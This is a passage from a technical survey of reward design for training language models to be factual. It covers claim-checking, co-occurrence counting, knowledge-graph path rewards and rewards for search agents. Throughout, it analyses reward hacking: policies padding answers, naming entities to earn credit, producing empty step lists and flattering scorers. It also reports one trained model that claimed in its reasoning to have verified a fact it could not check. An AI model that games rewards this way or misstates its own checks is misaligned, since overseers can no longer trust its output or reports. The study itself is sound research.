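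### Turning claim checks into a reward

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used VeriScore's claim counts in their reward but not its recall. An answer with F supported claims out of T earns F / (T + 1) for precision, plus λ log(1 + F) for detail, plus μ if a judge prefers it to the original model's answer. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

They designed it to prevent two kinds of reward hacking. If only precision counts, a model can score well by writing very little, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. If detail also counts, a model can pad its answer, as in the Leon Wildes example, or even answer every question with the same accurate encyclopaedia article.

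Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1 and tried three values of λ. The table shows what the reward gives three answers at these settings, before the extra 0.1 for an answer the judge prefers (using natural logarithms):

| Supported claims | Plain precision | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 30 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

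Plain precision would favour the answer with a single claim. Adding 1 to the denominator puts that answer last, even without the detail term. The answer with nine supported claims scores highest at all three settings of λ, but its lead over the answer with thirty supported and twenty unsupported claims narrows as λ increases. If λ were above about 0.20, the longer answer would score highest.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 questions, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each. They then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more. The results, averaged over six benchmarks, were:

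| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| λ = 0 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main result is a 23.1-point fall in the hallucination rate, as precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. This model had λ set to 0, which removes the detail term, but its answers still became more detailed. This suggests that the detail term is useful for adjusting the amount of detail but isn't needed to prevent short answers. Even GRPO with the precision term alone increased the number of supported claims to 30.0. Answers became shorter in the supervised stage instead, when training on the most precise answers reduced the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

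Chen and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO. For DPO, they chose pairs of answers that were similar in length but differed greatly in precision. DPO raised precision to 67.8%, almost as much as GRPO, but a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. This doesn't show that online training is better in itself, because they didn't consider relevance when choosing the pairs, and GRPO without the relevance term also had a win rate below 50%.

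Nearly a third of the trained model's claims still lacked support, though some of these may be true, since a search can miss a good source. The final evaluation used different language models from those that calculated the reward, which reduces the risk that the policy had only learned the quirks of the models that scored it. But both evaluations followed the VeriScore procedure, so a policy could still benefit from weaknesses in that procedure.

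### Making the checks fast enough

The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check each answer. Training on about 4,000 questions with four answers each means checking about 16,000 answers, which would take about three weeks one at a time. Chen and colleagues reduced the time to less than five seconds per answer, or under a day for the whole set.

They sped up the checks by running steps in parallel. The original program extracts claims one sentence at a time, while their version processes all the sentences together, runs the web searches at the same time and then checks all the claims in a batch. Eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model do the extraction and checking, on 32 GPUs separate from those that train the policy. The checks are much faster, but the amount of work does not fall to match, because each claim still needs a search and a verdict.

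The reward covers only the answer, not the reasoning before it. This avoids the risk that a policy learns to write reasoning to please the scorer, but it leaves false statements in the reasoning unpenalised. In one example, when asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out the founder and kept to more general statements. But it wrote in its reasoning that the hospital's address should be correct because it had "verified it before", although it had no search tool and could not have checked.

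### Counting names that appear together

Fan and colleagues wanted a reward that did not need a large model to read every sentence. With three questions per update, sixteen responses per question and five sentences per response, even 100 updates require 24,000 checks. Their method, CorVer, replaces each check with a word count:

- A model with half a billion parameters extracts a subject, a relation and an object from the sentence, such as "Michigan", "defeated" and "Seton Hall".
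- A program discards the relation and counts the places in a fixed copy of Wikipedia where the main words of the subject and object occur near each other, within a limit of 1,000 tokens.
- The count determines the reward for the sentence, according to the table below.

| Co-occurrences | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |
| No usable pair | 0 |

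The idea comes from earlier evidence that language models recall facts better when the names involved often appear together in text. Fan and colleagues tested whether these co-occurrence counts also predict if a statement is correct, using 700 sentences written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Of the sentences with no co-occurrences, 24% were correct, compared with 81% of those with 20 or more, and accuracy rose steadily in between. The researchers labelled the sentences themselves, using web searches and majority votes.

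The counts are therefore informative but often wrong. About a quarter of the sentences that get the largest penalty are true, and about a fifth of those that get the bonus are false. This may be why larger penalties did not help. Accuracy on TriviaQA was highest when the penalty for a count of zero was 0.2, and 3.4 points lower when it was 1.

Counts have the advantage of not depending on the memory of a judge that may share the policy's errors. When a response gave the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, as 11777 instead of 11779, GPT-4o-mini accepted the statement, but CorVer penalised the response because the town and the wrong code never occurred together.

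### How small rewards affect training

CorVer adds the sentence rewards to much larger rewards for the whole response. A correct final answer earns 2 points, and a wrong, refused or empty one loses 1. A well-formed answer earns another point, minus a penalty for excessive length. Each token gets the total for its response plus the reward for its sentence. CorVer then converts these sums into advantages using the group's mean and standard deviation.

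Suppose half the responses in a group are correct and all are well formed. The correct ones have totals of about 3 and the others about 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both about 1.5. In a correct response, a sentence with a high count gets an advantage of about +1.07, and a false sentence with a count of zero gets about +0.87, so training still encourages the false sentence, only slightly less. FSPO would have made the false sentence's advantage negative.

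The sentence rewards matter much more when every response in the group is correct. Suppose each response has two sentences of equal length. Both sentences have high counts in half the responses, and only one does in the other half, where the other sentence has a count of zero. The responses' average sentence rewards are then 0.10 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.075. Dividing by this small number gives the high-count sentences an advantage of +1 and the zero-count sentences an advantage of −3. With an answer-only reward, the policy would have learned nothing from this group.

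This amplification may help explain why such small rewards had a large effect. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 57.8% before training, 59.6% after training without the sentence rewards, and 66.2% after training with them. Using the sentence rewards without the reward for correct answers gave only 59.0%, so the two work much better together. Applying the average of the sentence rewards to the whole response gave 63.5%, so more than half of their benefit remained even without a separate reward for each sentence.

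### Faster training and slightly more factual reasoning

Fan and colleagues compared CorVer with FSPO and three other methods on four models and five sets of factual questions, with no documents available to the policy. CorVer had the highest accuracy in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. On the two Qwen3 models they timed, training with CorVer took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes, and the other methods took 5.5 to 10.4 times as long.

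The comparison with FSPO is the most informative because both methods generated the same number of responses and scored them without judges running on remote computers. CorVer finished 5.5 times faster and had higher average accuracy, at 35.5% compared with 32.0%. The other speed ratios are harder to interpret. Two methods had to wait for remote judges, and FoRAG generated only 400 responses on one model, compared with 4,800 for CorVer. Some methods were also designed for other purposes. *KnowRL* (2025), for example, rewards appropriate refusals, which this evaluation counted as errors.

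Better answers don't necessarily mean more truthful reasoning, so Fan and colleagues applied a version of FActScore to the reasoning of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 1,000 multi-hop questions:

| Measure | Before training | After CorVer |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts in all responses | 1,543 | 1,698 |
| Supported facts | 1,292 | 1,443 |
| Unsupported facts | 251 | 255 |
| Precision | 83.7% | 85.0% |
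| Responses with at least one fact to check | 61.4% | 67.9% |

The rise in precision is about one standard error if the facts are treated as independent samples, so it could easily be due to chance. The trained model stated more facts, and nearly all of the increase was in supported ones. CorVer's improvement in answers is much clearer than its effect on the truth of the reasoning.

The gains also depended on how well known the subject was. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity, accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of subjects, compared with 5.2 to 7.6 points for the other quarters. One might expect this from a reward that favours names that often appear together.

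### What the relation adds

CorVer discards the relation between two names, so it tests whether they are associated, but not how. Marie Curie spent most of her career in Paris, and the two names appear together throughout articles about her, so the false statement "Marie Curie was born in Paris" would almost certainly earn the full bonus. "Seton Hall defeated Michigan" would get the same count as "Michigan defeated Seton Hall", although Michigan won the 1989 college basketball final. Adding "not" to a sentence would normally leave the count unchanged too.

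CorVer can also miss errors in details outside the subject and object. One response said that the Philadelphia Flyers beat the Buffalo Sabres in the 1975 ice hockey finals by winning game 5 on May 19, but the deciding match was game 6 on May 27. CorVer extracted only that the team had defeated the Buffalo Sabres, found 16,484 co-occurrences and gave the whole sentence +0.1. It did penalise the next sentence, which invented a governor of Pennsylvania.

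The three kinds of check would treat the following sentences differently, assuming that FSPO's passages include Curie's birthplace:

| Sentence | Entailment (FSPO) | Web search (VeriScore) | Co-occurrence (CorVer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Curie was born in Warsaw." | +1 | Supported | Probably +0.1 |
| "Curie was born in Paris." | −1 | Unsupported | Probably +0.1 |
| A true sentence about two names that never occur together in Wikipedia | 0 | Supported, if the search finds a source | −0.2 |
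| "Wait, I should check that." | 0 | Not counted | 0 |

Fan and colleagues also tried checking the relation between the subject and object. When the two co-occurred 20 or more times, a second query added the words for the relation, and the reward dropped from +0.1 to −0.05 if that query found nothing. With this change, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 66.2% to 61.3%. They also tried extracting every subject and object in a sentence and using the lowest count, which might have caught more errors of detail, but the result was about the same.

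These were single training runs, and they don't show that relations are unimportant. A likely problem is that word matching is a poor way to check them. Wikipedia can express the same relation in many ways, so a search for "born" would miss a passage that gives Curie's birthplace as Warsaw, and it could match a page that mentions Curie, Paris and when her daughter was born. Recognising that two differently worded passages state the same fact requires running a model on them, and CorVer was designed to avoid that computation.

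## Rewards built from knowledge graphs and generated questions

Relations in ordinary text were hard to match with CorVer. A knowledge graph stores each fact in a fixed form, as a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw).

Triples that share an entity form a path:

Marie Curie → born in → Warsaw → lies on → Vistula

This path has two triples, or hops. A language model can turn it into the question "Which river flows through the city where Marie Curie was born?" The last entity on the path is the answer, and the reasoning should use the middle one, Warsaw. The developer gets a question, a checkable answer and an outline of the reasoning without paying an annotator, and can choose longer paths to create questions that require longer chains of facts.

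### Rewarding the entities on a path

In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) tested whether a model trained on questions from short paths through a knowledge graph could answer questions from longer ones. Their graph came from the Unified Medical Language System, a standard collection of medical terms and relations. They trained on 24,660 multiple-choice questions built from paths of one to three hops, each paired with its path and a reasoning trace generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their test, ICD-Bench, had 3,675 questions of two to five hops.

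They first used supervised fine-tuning on about 19,660 of the training questions to teach Qwen3-14B the medical facts. They then trained it with GRPO on the other 5,000, adding two rewards together. The answer reward is +0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The path reward is

path reward = φ · (1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × M), up to a maximum of 1.5

Coverage is the fraction of the words in the path's entities that also appear in the model's reasoning. M is 1 if at least two of them appear and 0 otherwise, and φ reduces the reward for repetitive text. For a three-hop path with four one-word entities and no repetition, the totals are:

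| Entities named | Path reward | Total if right | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | +1.6 | +0.5 |

A wrong answer that includes all four entities therefore scores higher than a right answer that includes one or none. The paper describes M as a constraint that discourages trivial matches, but the formula only uses it as a bonus, so a single match still gets 0.3.

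The order of the scores matters a great deal because Kansal and Jha sampled only two responses to each question. With a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however close their rewards are. If the wrong answer names every entity and the right one names only one, the wrong answer gets the full +1 and training pushes the policy towards it. This is probably rare, since most correct reasoning will name at least two entities.

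Small groups also make the path reward more useful. If a policy is right 70% of the time and samples two responses per question, both will be right or both wrong on 58% of questions. The policy learns nothing from those questions with an answer-only reward, but the path reward can still score the two responses differently.

### Longer paths and larger models

The trained model answered 83.62% of the test questions correctly, compared with 75.95% for a version trained on all 24,660 questions with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. Shuffling the wrong options lowered each model's accuracy by only about one point. Reinforcement learning added 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop questions, although neither length appeared in training. The model scored 89.33% on five-hop questions, its best result at any length.

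Kansal and Jha take the growing gain as evidence that the model learned to combine facts. But the pattern depends mainly on the five-hop questions, because the four-hop gain is no larger than the 7.7-point gain on the whole test. The five-hop questions also seem easier than average, since even the supervised model got about 78% of them right.

A question built from a long path doesn't always require long reasoning. One five-hop question is about a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, who is struggling to eat during chemotherapy. Her doctor is considering treatments to build muscle, and the right answer is to consider the risk of birth defects from anabolic steroids. The path behind the question goes through brain tumours and the cancer drug hydroxycarbamide before it reaches pregnancy and the steroid oxandrolone. The trained model answered correctly without mentioning either brain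 tumours or the cancer drug, because the answer depends only on the fact that anabolic steroids can harm a fetus. In training, leaving out two of the path's six entities would have limited its path reward to about 1.1.

The 14-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest general models at the time, on questions with longer paths. Their accuracy levelled off or fell as the paths grew longer. However, only the 14-billion-parameter model had been trained on thousands of questions from the same graph and generator. QwQ-Med-3, a 32-billion-parameter medical model, is a fairer comparison because it was trained on similar data. When both models took a majority vote of 16 answers, the smaller one scored 2.5 points lower on the easiest questions, one or two points higher on the middle three difficulty levels, and 59.1% to 49.7% on the hardest.

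### How much the path reward added

Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning may have come from the answer reward. Kansal and Jha compared several rewards on Qwen3-8B after supervised fine-tuning:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only, +1 or 0 | 79.46% |
| Answer only, +0.1 or −1 | 79.54% |
| Path and answer, +1 or 0 | 68.03% |
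| Path and answer, +0.1 or −1 | 82.20% |
| All types of reward together | 55.21% |

The answer reward alone raised accuracy by 8.7 points, and adding the path reward raised it by another 2.7. The path reward worked almost as well by itself, so naming the right entities seems to help the model find the answer.

The 14-point difference between the two combined rewards is hard to explain. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so only the gap between a right and a wrong answer matters, and that gap is 1.0 in one version and 1.1 in the other. As expected, the two answer-only runs differed by just 0.08 points. Kansal and Jha attribute the 14-point difference to the stronger penalty for wrong answers, but unstable training is a more likely cause. (The paper also gives 68.03% for a different reward in another experiment, so this may be a copying error.) If nearly identical rewards can lead to such different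 results, a gain of 2.7 points is weak evidence for the path reward. The 14-billion-parameter experiment can't show whether the path reward helps either, because it has no version trained with the answer reward alone.

Without supervised fine-tuning first, adding the path reward to the answer reward lowered scores by 1.8 to 3.3 points, whether models were trained on 5,000, 10,000 or all 24,660 questions.

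Two other rewards also failed. One divided the number of different words shared by the policy's reasoning and the Gemini trace by the total number of different words in both. Kansal and Jha concluded that it taught the policy to imitate the trace's style. It did worse than the answer reward alone in all three experiments without supervised fine-tuning, but better than the path reward in two of them.

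The other reward scored "thinking quality". Half of the score was for writing more than 20 characters, 30% for words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% for numbered lists. A policy could earn most of this reward without any medical reasoning, and the model learned to produce useless chains of steps. Combining all the rewards left the model almost 16 points less accurate than with supervised fine-tuning alone.

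### What matching words can show

The path reward scores the entities a response names but, like CorVer's counts, ignores the relations between them, so "Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Curie never visited Warsaw" earn the same credit.

A policy can also copy many of the path's entities from the question. A multiple-choice version of the Curie question would name Curie and list the Vistula as an option. A policy that discusses every option would mention both, whichever river it chose, and only "Warsaw" would indicate that it had found the missing fact. A one-hop path has two entities, so if the question names one and the options name the other, restating them earns the full path reward. This is less of a problem for clinical questions that describe a disease without naming it.

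*Explore-on-Graph* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the fraction of the path's triples that the reasoning matches in full. The relation must match as well as the entities, so the measure could miss a correct statement phrased in unexpected words.

Two later projects, *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) and *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), keep the word matching but give the path reward only if the final answer is right. With the first project's answer rewards of +0.1 and −1, a wrong answer can then never outscore a right one. However, a policy gets no credit for sound reasoning that ends with the wrong option.

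### Generated questions and checklists

In *Knowledge-to-Verification*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of gate directly. Their method, K2V, doesn't need an existing graph because a language model extracts entities and relations from text on a subject such as agriculture, law or medicine. A program then selects two connected triples and hides one of their three entities, and the language model writes a passage with a blank where that entity belongs. The hidden entity is the correct answer, so a fixed rule can check responses against it.

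For each question, the language model also writes a checklist of what good reasoning should include. A 7-billion-parameter judge marks each item yes or no. The reward is

reward = format + 6 × C + C × share of checklist passed

C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the format reward is at most 0.75. Yuan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different parts of this reward and tested it on existing exams, including MedQA's questions from the Chinese medical licensing exam:

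| Training | Agriculture (SeedBench) | Law (LawBench) | Medicine (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 62.82% | 43.27% | 78.45% |
| No checklist | 61.58% | 37.97% | 75.86% |
| Checklist also counts for wrong answers | 53.35% | 35.10% | 72.18% |
| No answer reward | 43.49% | 36.88% | 66.93% |

The checklist helped when it counted toward the reward only for right answers. When it also counted for wrong ones, the model did worse than with no checklist, and its responses grew longer as training pushed it to satisfy more items.

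This happened even though a right answer always scored far higher than a wrong one. The likely reason is the same as for OpenReward's ungated tool reward. When every response in a group is wrong, the extra reward alone determines which ones training reinforces. For example, if eight wrong responses are equally well formatted, and four pass 80% of the checklist and four pass 40%, their advantages are +1 and −1, as large as in a group where half the answers are right.

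Passing a checklist item doesn't always require reasoning. In one example, the policy has to name TRPV4, a gene linked to an inherited nerve disease. Four of the seven checklist items require facts already in the question, such as the gene's location on chromosome 12 and its role in calcium signalling, so a policy could pass them by paraphrasing the question. Yuan and colleagues say the checklist prevents simple keyword matching, but this example only partly supports that.

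K2V had the highest average accuracy for all four models in all three subjects, compared with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions and four other ways of generating questions. With K2V, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 83.0% in medicine, compared with 79.0% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version. Preparing the data took about 282 hours on one H100 GPU, mostly to build the graph.

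### Scorers trained on graph paths

A graph can also supply examples for training a process reward model. In *DPRM*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one scorer for graph paths and another for written reasoning. The path scorer learned from pairs of correct and incorrect paths, using the same kind of loss as DPO. The incorrect paths had a wrong entity, a wrong relation or two triples that did not connect.

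This training makes correct paths more probable under the scorer, and the change in probability serves as a reward for each step:

step reward = γ · log( probability after training / probability before training )

If training raises a step's probability from 20% to 60% and γ is 0.05, as in the paper, the reward is about 0.055. (The paper's printed formula also adds the previous step's term, but its definition of the step reward cancels that term.) The method scores every step without anyone labelling individual steps. Wang and colleagues also converted paths into sentences and reasoning into triples, so that each scorer could learn from the other's data.

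The scorers guide a language model as it answers. In each round, one scorer picks the best of eight candidate triples and the other picks the best of eight reasoning steps. On Complex WebQuestions, a set of multi-hop questions based on the general knowledge graph Freebase, the responses included a correct answer 73.0% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the best competing method. The paper reports this difference of 10.4 percentage points as a 16.6% improvement, which is the relative gain. F1, which also penalises wrong answers, was 59.9%, only half a point above the best competitor's. Some of the 10.4-point gain may therefore come from listing more possible answers.

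*SCPRM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addressed a different problem. Averaging step scores lets good steps make up for a bad one, so its scorer estimates the probability that each step is safe, meaning free of errors and irrelevant detours, and multiplies these probabilities. Suppose one path has steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95, and another has four steps at 0.70. The first path has a higher average than the second (0.74 compared with 0.70) but a lower product (0.09 compared with 0.24).

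Multiplication also penalises longer paths, since every extra step lowers the product. SCPRM compensates with a second term that estimates how close the path is to what the question asks for. For example, finding the microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) linked to breast cancer might require a path from a disease to a gene to a microRNA. A shorter path that stops at a gene would score poorly on this term.

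SCPRM guides a tree search, which extends promising paths while exploring others. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it found a correct answer more often than the best competing method using GPT-4o-mini, by 85.0% to 83.1% on medical questions, 82.3% to 81.3% on legal questions and 73.3% to 72.8% on Complex WebQuestions. The average gain of 1.18 points is smaller than the standard deviation of SCPRM's results on each set, which ranged from 1.9 to 3.3 points. The evidence for the design is stronger, since removing the multiplied probabilities lowered accuracy by about 10 to 12 points on each set.

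Wang's and Chen's groups both found that the scores can help choose a path. Neither group trained a policy with its scorer, so their results don't show whether a policy could learn to exploit the scores.

### When the graph is incomplete or wrong

A reward built from a knowledge graph can mark a valid answer wrong if the graph is missing facts. For example, if the graph lists only one of two drugs that treat a disease, the reward may accept only that drug as the answer to a generated question, though both are correct. Yuan and colleagues had a language model compare 1,000 passages with the graph built from them, and it judged that the graph contained only about 67% of the passages' entities and 73% of their relations.

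Two doctoral students found that 97% of 200 entities and 95.5% of 200 relations sampled from the graph matched their source passages. The passages themselves could still be wrong or outdated, and a graph can keep an old treatment guideline long after doctors have abandoned it.

Generating the questions can also introduce errors. One of Kansal and Jha's questions states that a patient has normal levels of two complement proteins, which are part of the immune system. But the answer marked correct gives an overactive complement system as part of the cause, which is at least an awkward fit with those normal levels.

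A path reward can also undervalue sound reasoning that departs from the expected path. "Curie was born in the Polish capital, which lies on the Vistula" is a good argument, but it loses part of the reward because it never names Warsaw. *Reward on Path* (2026) learns from known answers which paths are useful, instead of treating every shortest path as equally good. Training an existing path generator on the best of these paths raised its F1 by 5.4 points on WebQSP, another set of Freebase questions, and by 4.1 on Complex WebQuestions. This method makes the choice of path more flexible, but a policy that reasons in ordinary language may still use facts that the graph lacks.

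Testing on questions from the same graph can hide all these problems. If the graph has an outdated fact, a model that learned it in training is marked right, and a model that answers with the current fact is marked wrong. Most of Kansal and Jha's test questions share at least one triple with a training question, though only 1% share a chain of three. Accuracy was 82.0% on questions with no shared triples, so the model did not rely heavily on paths it had already seen. But the training and test questions came from the same graph and were written by the same method, so this doesn't show how well the model would do on questions from other sources.

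Yuan and colleagues recreated the question generator that Kansal and Jha used, applied it to a graph built from Chinese medical texts, and trained models on the resulting questions. On three existing sets of medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.7%, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's barely changed, from 55.9% to 56.1%. K2V raised these averages to 69.1% and 62.9%. The experiment tested the generated questions but not the path reward, and the recreated generator may be worse than the original. It still shows that training on questions from a medical graph doesn't reliably improve a model's results on other medical exams.

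## Rewarding how a model searches and uses what it finds

Training on questions built from a knowledge graph teaches a policy to connect facts, but the policy must already have learned the facts themselves. A search agent can look them up by sending queries to a search program while it reasons and reading the passages that come back. To do this well, it has to learn when to search, what to search for and how to use the results.

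### One reward at the end

Researchers call an agent's complete attempt at a question a trajectory. For the question about the river in Marie Curie's birthplace, it might go as follows:

- The agent reasons that it needs Curie's birthplace and searches for "Marie Curie birthplace".
- The search program adds three passages to the agent's input, and one of them gives Warsaw.
- The agent notes this, reasons that it now needs the river, and searches for "river in Warsaw".
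- It reads that the Vistula flows through the city and answers "Vistula".

Search-R1, the agent on which much of the later work builds, learned to search from a reward based only on its final answer. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The training data came from Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple factual questions, and HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. The training loss excludes tokens from retrieved passages because the policy did not generate them.

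This reward can't distinguish a good search from a bad one. An agent that looks up Curie's birthplace three times and then names the Vistula gets 1, and so does an agent that ignores every passage and recalls the river from memory. An agent that finds both facts but answers "Warsaw" gets 0, although only its last step was wrong.

### Three checks on a trajectory

To find out how common such failures are, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, defined three checks:

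- The query should follow from the thought before it. If the agent has just reasoned that it needs a birthplace, it should search for a birthplace.
- The thought after a search should use the results, by summarising them or drawing a valid conclusion from them.
- The final answer should follow from the last thought, so that the agent does not introduce a new claim at the end.

The paper calls all three checks faithfulness, but only the check on the use of results resembles the usual meaning of the term, which is that documents support what the model writes. Each check only compares one piece of text with the next, so none of them tests whether the written reasoning shows how the model actually reached its answer.

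The researchers scored each check with two scorers and measured how often they agreed. For queries, they used an entailment model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. For the use of results, they used the same judge and a smaller scorer they had trained to imitate a judge. For the final answer, they used the entailment model and a text match, which passes the answer if its words appear in the last thought. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 on HotpotQA. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

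| Check | Pass rate, by scorer | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query follows from thought | Judge 81.7%, entailment 76.7% | 83.1% | 0.13 |
| Next thought uses results | Judge 56.4%, trained scorer 57.5% | 84.7% | 0.67 |
| Answer follows from last thought | Text match 77.4%, entailment 46.1% | 68.0% | 0.39 |

The agent therefore wrote sensible queries but used the results properly in only 56% of cases. On Natural Questions the figure was 68.5%.

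Zhou and colleagues attribute the low kappa for queries to the high pass rate, which makes chance agreement likely, but this explains only part of it. Scorers with pass rates of 81.7% and 76.7% would agree about 67% of the time by chance, so the actual agreement of 83.1% would give a kappa of about 0.49. Either the printed kappa is a mistake or the figures come from different samples.

The scorers' results differed most on the final answer, largely because of its form. "Vistula" is a single word, and an entailment model is trained on full statements, so it often rejects an answer that plainly follows from the reasoning. The researchers chose the text match for that reason. But the text match would pass "It can't be the Vistula", which contains the word, and fail a correct paraphrase.

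An agent's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it used evidence. DeSA, another agent trained on final answers, matched the reference answer on 42.4% of HotpotQA questions, close to Search-R1's 43.3%. But it used the search results properly in its reasoning only 16.0% of the time. A version of Search-R1 with an added format reward reached 43.6% accuracy and used the results 23.6% of the time. After reading the passages, it often restated what it needed to find and searched again, until it reached the search limit and had to answer.

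These agents probably used the passages more than their scores indicate. A language model can draw on a passage in its input without writing about it, and an agent that ignored its search results would be unlikely to do as well as one that used them. The check measures whether the evidence appears in the written reasoning. Readers need it there to verify the answer, but a low score doesn't prove that the search was useless.

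### Training with the checks

The researchers then added the checks to Search-R1's reward and called the method VERITAS:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × use of results + 0.02 × answer follows from last thought

The researchers left out the check on queries because the agents already did well on it. A large judge model would have been too slow and expensive to use during training, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples from Search-R1's trajectories and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on most of them to act as the scorer. On the remaining examples, the scorer's labels matched Claude's 89.9% of the time. One researcher also labelled 100 examples by hand. The scorer matched 91 of these labels, and Claude matched 85.

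Training used PPO and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The results below are averages over seven question sets:

| Reward | Exact match | Uses results | Answer follows from last thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| With use of results | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| With last-thought check | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| With both | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

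The paper's headline gains of about 14% and 7.7% are relative. The version with both checks improved by 8.5 percentage points on the use of results and 6.2 points on the final answer. The reward for the last thought seems unnecessary, because the reward for using results produced the same improvement in that check without it.

The improvement in the use of results is less certain than it looks, because the scorer that supplied the reward also graded the trained policy. The researchers point out that they measured the original agents with a different judge, which makes the 56% figure more credible but not the gain from training. If the policy had learned to write phrases that the scorer rates highly, such as "According to the passage", both the reward and the evaluation score would have gone up.

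Exact match, which does not depend on the scorer, rose by 1.4 to 1.6 points. Three training runs of the version that rewards the use of results gave 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, so the gain is unlikely to come from one lucky run, though the baseline was a single model. It isn't clear that better use of evidence caused the gain, because on 2WikiMultiHopQA accuracy rose from 38.1% to 41.9% with both checks while the use of results hardly changed, from 34.9% to 35.6%.

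The timing of the extra reward also mattered. VERITAS trains on the final answer alone for one pass through the data, then phases in the checks over half a pass. Rewarding the use of results from the start raised the average score for that use from 69.7% to 76.6%, but it lowered exact match from 44.7% to 43.3%, about the same as Search-R1. The researchers describe this as reward hacking. A policy that learns early to comment on every passage may never try enough different ways of searching. Weights above 0.05 for the extra reward also reduced accuracy.

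### Scoring steps by where they lead

VERITAS requires a trained scorer and a definition of good reasoning. A developer can avoid both by estimating how likely each step is to lead to the right answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, did this with a method called ReasonRAG. GPT-4o explored a tree of possible queries, extracts from passages and answers, and the method scored each partial trajectory by completing it several times:

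step score = average over completions of (answer score × α^number of steps)

The answer score measures word overlap with the reference. α is at most 1, and any value below 1 makes longer routes score lower. If α were 0.9, a right answer would count for 0.73 after three steps and 0.53 after six. The researchers used the scores to build 13,289 pairs of better and worse steps from 4,603 questions, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the pairs with DPO.

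They also trained the same model on final answers alone, following Search-R1's method. Exact match, averaged over five question sets, came out as follows:

| Training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Imitating the better steps | 23.9% |
| Final answers, 5,000 questions | 21.3% |
| Final answers, 10,000 questions | 32.0% |
| Step preferences, about 5,000 questions | 34.5% |

ReasonRAG also scored slightly higher than Search-R1 trained on 90,000 questions, which reached 32.8%. The researchers conclude that process rewards use data more efficiently. ReasonRAG did use fewer questions, but the training algorithms also differed, and its step preferences came from GPT-4o's exploration, while the policies trained on final answers had to explore for themselves. Imitating GPT-4o's better steps gave only 23.9%, so copying a stronger model doesn't explain the result. But the contrast between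 better and worse steps still provides information from GPT-4o that an answer reward doesn't. Answer-only training also improved from 21.3% to 32.0% when the number of questions doubled, which suggests that the smaller run had barely begun to learn.

ReasonRAG's scores are value labels, so a false step can still score highly. Wang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *ProRAG*, therefore used tree search only to generate alternatives. For 728 questions, they collected pairs of steps that continued the same trajectory in different ways and had GPT-4o choose the more logical step in each pair. People agreed with GPT-4o on 96% of 50 pairs. They then trained a scorer on 8,255 such comparisons, in the same way that InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings.

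ProRAG first fine-tunes the policy on steps that the scorer rates highly, then trains it with a variant of GRPO. It calculates separate advantages for the final answer and for each step, and adds them:

advantage = answer advantage + β × step advantage

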